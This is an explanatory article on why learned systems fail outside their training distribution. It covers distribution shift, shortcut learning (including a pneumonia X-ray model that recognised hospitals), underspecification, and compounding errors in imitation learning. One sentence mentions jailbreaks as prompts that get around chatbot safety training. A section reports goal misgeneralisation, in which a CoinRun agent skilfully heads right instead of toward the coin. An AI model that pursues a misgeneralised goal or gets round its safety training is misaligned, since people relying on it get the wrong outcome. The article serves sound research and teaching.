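# Out-of-distribution failure in learned systems and the gap between imitation and competence

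## What does it mean for a learned system to be outside its training distribution?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than hand-written rules. Speech recognisers, chatbots and the vision software in driverless cars are all learned systems. Such systems can match skilled people on inputs that resemble their examples and do far worse on inputs that don't. Engineers call the unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), though they use the term loosely for several different things.

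### Training by example

To build a learned system, engineers collect pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as a photograph and the word "cat", a recording and its transcript, or the view through a windscreen and the steering angle a human driver chose. They then take a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, usually a neural network, and use a procedure that changes those numbers bit by bit until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Freeborn (2026) points out in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that this is, taken literally, curve fitting. The most common type of network divides the space of possible inputs into a huge number of small regions and applies a simple linear formula in each.

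A function could score perfectly on its training examples by storing them, so engineers hold some examples back from training and measure accuracy on those. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The test score predicts performance in real use only on the assumption that training examples, test examples and future inputs are all independent draws from one distribution. The training distribution is the mix of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. For a driving system, it includes how much of the data shows motorways and how much shows rain.

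The held-out test can't check that assumption. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) observes that engineers almost always pick the test set at random from the same collection as the training set, so it has the same gaps. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes developers who added synthetic images from a game engine to the training data for a car's roadside detector. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed disastrously in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture.

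### Three kinds of shift

A learned system is trained on examples from a distribution P(x, y), where x is an input and y is the right output, and used on examples from a distribution Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that Q differs from P. The joint probability factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and each standard kind of shift changes one factor.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed, meaning that the inputs differ from those in training but the right answer for any given input is the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The same problem arises with a car's cameras. It also arises when a speech recogniser that learned from people reading aloud in quiet rooms has to recognise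 speech in a car with its windows down.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. Each pedestrian looks much as before, but a detector that learned to classify ambiguous shapes as "no pedestrian" will be wrong more often. The same problem affects a speech recogniser trained on everyday conversation and moved to a hospital pharmacy. Drug names sound the same there, but they were rare in training, so the system favours common words that sound similar.

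Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same input calls for a different output. As a car's brakes wear, the same speed and pedal pressure produce a longer stopping distance, and a model that learned the old relationship will dangerously underestimate it. Dive into Deep Learning notes that Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks. A voice-ordering system trained in one region could recognize every word correctly in another and still send the wrong drink.

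Authors use these terms differently, and real changes often mix the three types of shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the groups within the data stay the same and only their proportions change.

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for American speakers and 25% wrong for Scottish ones. If nine in ten speakers are American, its overall error is 7%. If the proportions are reversed, the overall error rises to 23%, although the system works no worse for either group.

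We have to assume something about how Q relates to P. Dive into Deep Learning describes a case in which the photographs stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, so studying the new photographs alone could not reveal the change. Covariate shift is more tractable, because engineers can weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. This correction fails when an input that occurs in use had zero probability in training, because its weight would be infinite.

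### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

Distribution shift describes whole populations of inputs. A single input can also be unfamiliar, in several ways that call for different remedies.

A rare input has a small but positive probability under P. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that occurs in only a few training images. Sinha and colleagues note that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when P and Q are identical. More data from the same source helps, but slowly. A sign that appears once in 100,000 images will appear about ten times in a million.

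An input has no training coverage if its probability under the training distribution is zero, or so low that no realistic sample would include it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Adding another million European images to the training data would not cover that sign.

New combinations of familiar parts are harder to classify as inside or outside the training distribution. Training data might contain roadworks by day and clear roads by night, but never roadworks at night. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) deals with a severe case, in which the data vary along one factor at a time. With ten conditions that can each be on or off, such data cover 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Whether a system copes with the rest depends on whether it learned the parts separately. Sinha and colleagues mention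 a robot that identifies pans partly by the kitchen behind them, and so fails to identify a pan on a sofa. The kitchen is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in training but not in general.

Finally, an adversary may build an input to cause a failure. Spammers do this when they write messages unlike any that a filter's makers collected. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a chatbot's safety training, as OOD inputs too. The frequencies in P are a poor guide to how often such inputs will arrive, because someone who finds one that works can send it again. The inputs also needn't look strange, since a change too small for a person to notice in an image can be enough to cause a failure.

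### Why the boundary is blurred

Nobody can write down the distribution P for photographs, sound or web text. Engineers have only a sample from it, and most of the relevant differences are matters of degree. For example, background noise in a recording can rise by any amount, and there is no decibel level at which the recording leaves the distribution. Performance also tends to decline gradually as inputs move away from the training data, as it did in Lohn's experiments. Sinha and colleagues say that the field has no generally agreed, precise definition of OOD data.

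Training on the open web has made it harder to tell whether a test image is outside the training distribution. Researchers used to test image classifiers with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage that the training pictures lacked. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed in *LAION-C* that LAION, a huge collection of web images, already contains plenty of such damage. They therefore devised six stranger distortions, including pictures rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the new set scored about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The new set is therefore further from LAION, but that doesn't prove it is outside the training distribution. The best models also matched or beat the best human observers on these images, so unfamiliar images don't always cause models to fail.

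Text presents the same difficulty. To get a clean case, *At the Edge of Understanding* trained a small language model from scratch on machine-written children's stories with almost no spelling mistakes, then added typos. A case this clean is hard to construct for a commercial model trained on much of the internet, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check.

A common geometric definition calls prediction inside the convex hull of the training examples interpolation, and prediction outside it extrapolation. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched round the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this distinction is of little use for modern data. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there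 are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples. At 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion examples, and even a tiny colour photograph has some 3,000 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

The definition also fails when applied to a network's internal representation instead of pixels. When Balestriero and colleagues used 10 dimensions of one representation, 90% of ImageNet test photographs fell inside the convex hull of the training data. With 20 dimensions, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. By this definition, an image classifier is extrapolating in nearly every case it gets right.

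Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the earlier measurements were made in the wrong space. The last layer of the networks he studied had 128 units, but a second network could compress their activity to 8 numbers, sometimes 4, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. Closeness to training examples also predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. The networks were small and the images simple, so the result may not carry over to large models. Freeborn thinks each side is probably right about its own space, which seems sensible. Distance from the training data is informative, but it is a matter of degree and depends on how we define nearness.

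### Imitation, competence and the operational design domain

Imitation means reproducing recorded behaviour in situations like those in the record. Competence means being able to do a task across the range of conditions it covers, including those absent from training. Both definitions concern what a system does, so tests can provide evidence of either. They leave open whether competence amounts to understanding.

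Freeborn recounts a small experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network handled even numbers near those in its training data correctly but gave nonsense for odd ones. This counts as competence within a modest range if the task is to repeat even numbers, but as imitation if the task is to repeat any number. A claim of competence therefore means little unless it specifies which conditions the task covers.

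For automated vehicles, that statement is the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is approved to drive. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the engineering definition from the standard SAE J3016, which refers to the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". One system's ODD might be restricted-access motorways in slow traffic and fair weather. In April 2026, California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, adopted rules that require most manufacturers to test for at least 50,000 autonomous miles throughout the intended ODD before they apply to deploy.

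A vehicle can stay within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is approved to drive in, and still meet inputs that its software can't handle. This is because people specify the ODD in advance, while the training distribution depends on what the data happened to contain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that lies inside a European car's ODD but that the car's software may never have learned. A Chinese sign would lie outside both the car's ODD and its training distribution. They add that a model can fail to learn a sign even with adequate training data, because of how its engineers set up the training.

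### A worked example

A curve with one input and one output shows the problem without the complications of images or speech. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers on the sine function between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. They measured the average size of the error as a percentage of the average size of the true values.

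| True curve | Training interval | Error inside | Test interval | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | −π to π | 0.3% | π to 3π | 155.9% |
| x² | 1 to 2 | 1.2% | 2 to 10 | 85.1% |

A program that always answered zero would score 100% on this measure, so the sine network did worse outside its interval than that program would. Its output levelled off there, while the true curve keeps rising and falling. For the x² curve, the true values never exceeded 4 in training but average about 41 in the test interval.

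More careful fitting inside the interval wouldn't have fixed this, because the data there are compatible with more than one continuation. The polynomial x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9! stays within about 0.01 of the sine between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is close to 800. Suppose two candidate curves have a root-mean-square difference of ε within the interval, and someone has n observations with noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee identifying the true curve with probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 observations, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, that ceiling is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 10,000 observations it rises above 99% for that pair, but it is lower for pairs that are closer together.

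An assumption about the curve does help. When the researchers gave the same network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error outside the interval fell from 155.9% to 0.3%. Both inputs repeat every 2π, so the training data had already covered the input values at each test point. The x² curve needed a different assumption. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns x² into a straight line, and a straight-line fit to those logarithms had an error of 3.2% outside the interval. A neural network given the same logarithms was still off by 83.3%. Smoothness can also serve as an assumption. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives how far beyond the training region predictions stay reliable, given how regular the target function is.

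## Why can a system with high test scores have learned the wrong rule?

In the sine example, many curves fitted the training points but differed outside them. Similarly, several rules can fit the same training pictures or sounds by using different features. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

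At least three rules sort the training pictures correctly: by shape, by position, and by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All of them also pass a held-out test from the same source, so only data that differ systematically from the training set can reveal whether a system relies on a shortcut.

### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel, and the two animals are equally common. The animal's shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, with errors when something hides part of the animal. Shape is the causal feature, because the kind of animal determines it wherever the photograph is taken. The background, grass or sand, is incidental, but it gives the right answer 95% of the time in the training photographs. The classifier then has to work on photographs from zoos, where the background is unrelated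 to the animal.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 90% | 90% |
| Follow the background | 95% | 50% |

An engineer who picks the rule with the better test score gains 5 percentage points in the test but loses 40 in use. Combining the features doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the two features disagree on 14% of the training photographs (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95), and the background gives the right label for 68% of those. The best rule for the training data therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree. In the zoo photographs, they disagree half the time, and the background gives the right label in only 10% of those cases.

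Here the training data favour the wrong rule, and more photographs from the same source would only confirm the choice. Suppose instead that the background predicts the label correctly in 90% of the training photographs. Both rules then score 90%, and no combination of them does better, so training error gives no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on something built into the learner, and accuracy in use will be 90% or 50% depending on which rule it learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the first situation a structural failure and the second underspecification.

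*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that fits the first situation. A feature is spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not in use. In the 95% version of the example, a photograph containing a cow-like shape has a 90% chance of showing a cow. During training, a grass background raises that chance to 99% and a sand background lowers it to 32%. In use, the background doesn't change it.

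*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that shortcut learning has no single agreed definition. The definition above leaves out cases in which the core feature is always right, because a second feature can't improve accuracy then. Learners can still rely on shortcuts in those cases.

### What learners prefer

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data from two features and made one more available by multiplying its signal. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied on the more available one. Networks also relied on a feature that was right 85% of the time more than its accuracy warranted, at the expense of one that was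 right 90% of the time, when the less accurate feature's signal was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. In pictures of coloured circles and squares, making a shape larger had the same effect as strengthening its signal. This effect of size may be why backgrounds are such common shortcuts.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number always indicated the right answer. Another, ten times as large, matched it 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on test data in which the large number matched the right answer only 10% of the time.

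The standard training procedure pushes such a model towards the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by a set margin. The shortcut is a large input, so the model can use it with only a small weight. The shortcut gets about 100 of the 1,000 training examples wrong, and the model fits those by memorising their noise. On test data, accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut was right and 30% where it was wrong. The shortcut was wrong on nine in ten test examples, so overall accuracy was about 36%.

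Puli and colleagues proposed training methods that even out the margins. But *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proves that shortcuts can dominate even when margins are controlled, so margins are not the only cause.

More data can sometimes overcome a preference for easy features. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and a simpler type of network on parity features. A parity feature depends on whether an odd or even number of certain switches are on, and the network has to discover which switches count. With two such features and at least 80,000 examples, both types of network learned to use the better feature in every case. Paren then combined five simple features, each right 60% of the time, with one complex feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both types usually struggled to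 use the complex feature once it involved ten or more switches. Unlimited fresh examples helped the simpler networks but often made the transformers do worse. These were small networks trained on artificial data, so we can infer little about commercial systems from the thresholds.

The shortcut is also easy to misidentify. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that image classifiers rely strongly on surface texture and largely ignore overall shape, so that they label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that the composite pictures used to show this gave texture an unfair advantage by spreading it over the background too. They instead removed one type of cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small tiles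 of the picture, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures, and the same network kept 62% when trained with a modern recipe. With its original training, the network did depend on a narrower set of cues than people do, but its shortcut probably wasn't texture.

### The X-ray model that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained a network on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new X-rays from those two systems and on X-rays from Indiana.

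AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients from the training hospitals by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so much of the 0.931 could have come from recognising the hospital. Within a single hospital, where recognising it doesn't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The network had therefore learned something about pneumonia, but much less than one would infer from an AUC of 0.931.

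A separate network identified the hospital each image came from with 99.95% accuracy for NIH and 99.98% for Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether differences in disease rates were responsible, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

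| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the internal score rose and the external score fell. The same pattern appeared when the NIH had the higher pneumonia rate. The external figures are imprecise because the Indiana set contained only 39 cases. Pooling hospitals may still have helped. In the original experiment, networks trained on one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, both below the pooled network's 0.815, though the margins of error overlap.

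Some medical shortcuts would still work at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which one model's AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The patients without drains include those who haven't been treated yet, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

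### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model to show how underspecification arises. In the model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second.

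Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, so they can have far more such ties. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. The spread depended on the type of damage, and for brightened pictures the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

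The researchers found similar differences in language models. They trained 100 versions of a model to judge how similar two sentences were, and all of them agreed well with human ratings. They then tested whether each version linked occupations with women or men. The correlation between those links and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others.

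In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times to the same 460 hours of clear read speech, changing only the random seed. They measured word error rate, which is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number spoken. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the rate varied by 0.04 percentage points between the six versions. On Common Voice, a more diverse collection of recordings from volunteers, it varied by 8.57 points, and the version with the best score on the first test had the worst on the second. Training on 960 hours of more diverse speech reduced the seed's influence on error gaps between groups of speakers, but didn't remove it.

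*PolyPythias* (2025) reports that accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds in fifty training runs of language models, with two outlying runs. The benchmarks were ordinary ones, not stress tests, so close agreement on them is compatible with underspecification.

If an engineer trains many copies of a model from different random seeds and keeps whichever does best on a stress test, that copy may not do best on other data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often it could be proved that small changes to an image would leave a model's answer unchanged. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 0.966, but for images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311. Allowing for seed variation also raises the evidence needed to say that one medical-imaging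 model is better than another, as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation.

### Keeping the skill and missing the target

When a system takes actions, learning the wrong rule can lead it to pursue the wrong outcome skilfully, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The program that played the game, called an agent, was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward.

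In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, although the rest of the level varied, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It might have learned to go to the wall there, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

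An agent that loses its skill instead dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as low reward combined with behaviour that is better explained as pursuing some goal than as following a fixed routine. In a simple grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a policy that went to where the target used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. "Goal" here only describes behaviour, and the calculation is impractical in large environments. The distinction still matters for safety, because an agent that has kept its skills can do more damage than one that is stuck.

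Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The training objective also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the largest expected shortfall from the best possible result.

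### Are the datasets to blame?

All of these failures could be blamed on the data. Nobody could tell from the star and moon pictures alone which rule the researchers intended. When Zech and colleagues equalised the disease rates, the gap between hospitals almost disappeared, and moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed CoinRun. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* also cites Rafferty and Rajan, who tested models on four collections of chest X-rays, found no network design that was consistently robust, and concluded that the datasets were the main cause of failure.

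For structural failures, the objection is largely right. Any method that only maximises training accuracy will rely on the background if it predicts the label 95% of the time and the shape does so only 90% of the time. Systems that copy human drivers can similarly learn misleading cues, an error known as causal confusion. More data alone doesn't fix this, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

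The objection doesn't explain why D'Amour's 50 classifiers differed, since they had the same data and the same design. Better data might have ruled out the worse classifiers, but with the data they had, chance events in training determined which rule each one learned. In other cases, the learner's design determines the rule. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in a picture, could not have used the position shortcut for stars and moons. Puli's linear model relied on a worse feature even though its data contained a perfect one.

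Training several copies on the same data can therefore help with diagnosis, but only if they behave differently under a stress test, which shows that the data did not determine the rule. If they all fail in the same way, the cause may be the data or a bias the copies share. In CoinRun, the coin and the right-hand end of the level predicted reward equally well during training, yet the agents consistently went right whichever seed the researchers used.

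## Why does copying an expert's actions not give the expert's skill?

A driving system can copy an expert almost perfectly on recorded drives and still fail once it controls the car. Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, which have no effect on the next picture, its mistakes help determine what the cameras record next. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge of the road, where human drivers seldom go, so the training data contain few examples from there.

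Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats copying an expert as an ordinary prediction problem. A system is trained to predict the expert's actions from the expert's observations. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the system's own observations to actions.

### ALVINN

The method's best-known early example is *ALVINN* (1989), in which Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder. It learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

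Those curves came from geometry, so the first ALVINN didn't imitate anybody. Pomerleau already hoped to train it on a human driver, and he warned that it would need examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of accurate driving.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau's network learned to steer a van while a person drove it for about five minutes. Since the person kept to the middle of the road, the recordings never showed how to get back there. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted each image sideways to make 14 more, seven on each side in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering direction for each. The trained network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on several kinds of road, but it had learned to return to the middle from Pomerleau's adjustments rather than from the driver.

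### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much a policy's own errors can hurt its performance. Suppose a task has T steps (its horizon), each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert visits, which an ordinary held-out test estimates. The bound on the extra cost then follows in four steps.

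1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate in the expert's situations at that step.
2. After the mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went. The test gives no information about its error rate there, so assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 at that step and every later one. This adds up to T − t + 1.
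3. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding over all steps gives a total of at most Σ ε_t(T − t + 1). If the error rate is the same at every step, this is ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2.
4. The sum can be larger if errors are concentrated near the start. But no term exceeds ε_t·T, and the ε_t add up to εT, so the extra cost is never more than εT².

If the T predictions were unrelated, the expected number of mistakes would be only εT. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that the bound is tight, so on some problems the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of T.

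Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of error per step on a 100-step task. If it always recovers at once, it makes 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake on average. If it never recovers, every step after its first mistake is also wrong, so its chance of being wrong at step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 mistakes. More than a third of runs contain no mistakes, and the rest average 59.

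| Steps in the task | Mistakes if it recovers at once | Mistakes if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the mistakes in the last column by about 70. The growth has to slow down eventually, because a policy can make at most 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 steps. Both policies would score 99% on a held-out test of the expert's recorded situations, so that test can't distinguish them.

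Ross and colleagues saw the same thing in video games. They trained a policy to steer a kart from recordings of a human player, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Adding more of the human's laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck up against obstacles, a position that never occurred in its training data.

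According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, neither overfitting nor too small a network explains the failure in Ross and Bagnell's experiments. The error on held-out data was close to the training error, and even a simple linear policy could do the task well.

### Asking the expert again

If the trouble is that the expert never visited the policy's situations, one remedy is to ask the expert about them. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

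1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

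In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

How well DAgger works depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues, 2025) compares a walker on a wide, flat field, where u is small, with one on a narrow mountain ridge, where u is very large. With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the lowest error rate any policy in the class can achieve on the situations the learners got into. If u doesn't depend on T, this bound grows in proportion to T. On the ridge, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

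In the kart game, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. The expert had to supply about 1,000 steering labels per round, or 20,000 over 20 rounds, which takes over an hour of play at five labels per second. Mario took 100,000 labels in total, although the expert there was a program. The theoretical guarantee can require far more rounds than the experiments used, of order u²T² when each round collects only a few runs. With a real car, someone also has to let a half-trained policy drive to find out where it goes wrong.

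### When does error grow with the length of the task?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that copying recorded data isn't always worse than questioning an expert interactively, although these results had suggested for years that it was inherently worse. The paper studied behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it gave the expert's action a lower probability. Language models learn with the same loss.

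The older argument adds up the chances of an error at each step. Foster and colleagues instead bounded the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a complete run. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy's expected shortfall is at most about R·log|Π|/n, where R is the largest total reward available in the task, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of the task, T, doesn't appear in this bound, so if R stays the same, a task twice as long needs no more demonstrations. If there is a reward at every step, R grows with T, but the bound still grows only linearly.

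This is consistent with the example of 37 mistakes, which holds the error rate per step at 1% however long the task is. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed and ask how well a policy can learn from them. Their result requires that one of the candidate policies match the expert exactly and that the same parameters govern every step. If each step has its own policy, the extra factor of T comes back. For experts who act partly at random, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall didn't increase with the horizon.

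The mathematics also assumes that the learner matches the expert's exact action most of the time. That is possible when the actions are words or button presses, but a predicted steering angle is nearly always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the resulting error can grow far faster than quadratically. They constructed tasks in which the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system settles by itself after a disturbance. Even in these tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the expert's recordings can have an error exponentially larger than its error on the expert's own data. For example, if a one-millimetre deviation grows by 10% per step, it reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

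The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings aren't enough to determine which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any policy that imitates well therefore risks destabilising the system it is in. In a simulation of such a task, doing nothing and acting at random both gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller errors than all of them by the end.

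This result does not apply to some policies, including those that choose among several distinct actions at random or commit to a sequence of actions at a time. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. But if the system is unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from an expert's ordinary runs can avoid exponential growth in error in every case.

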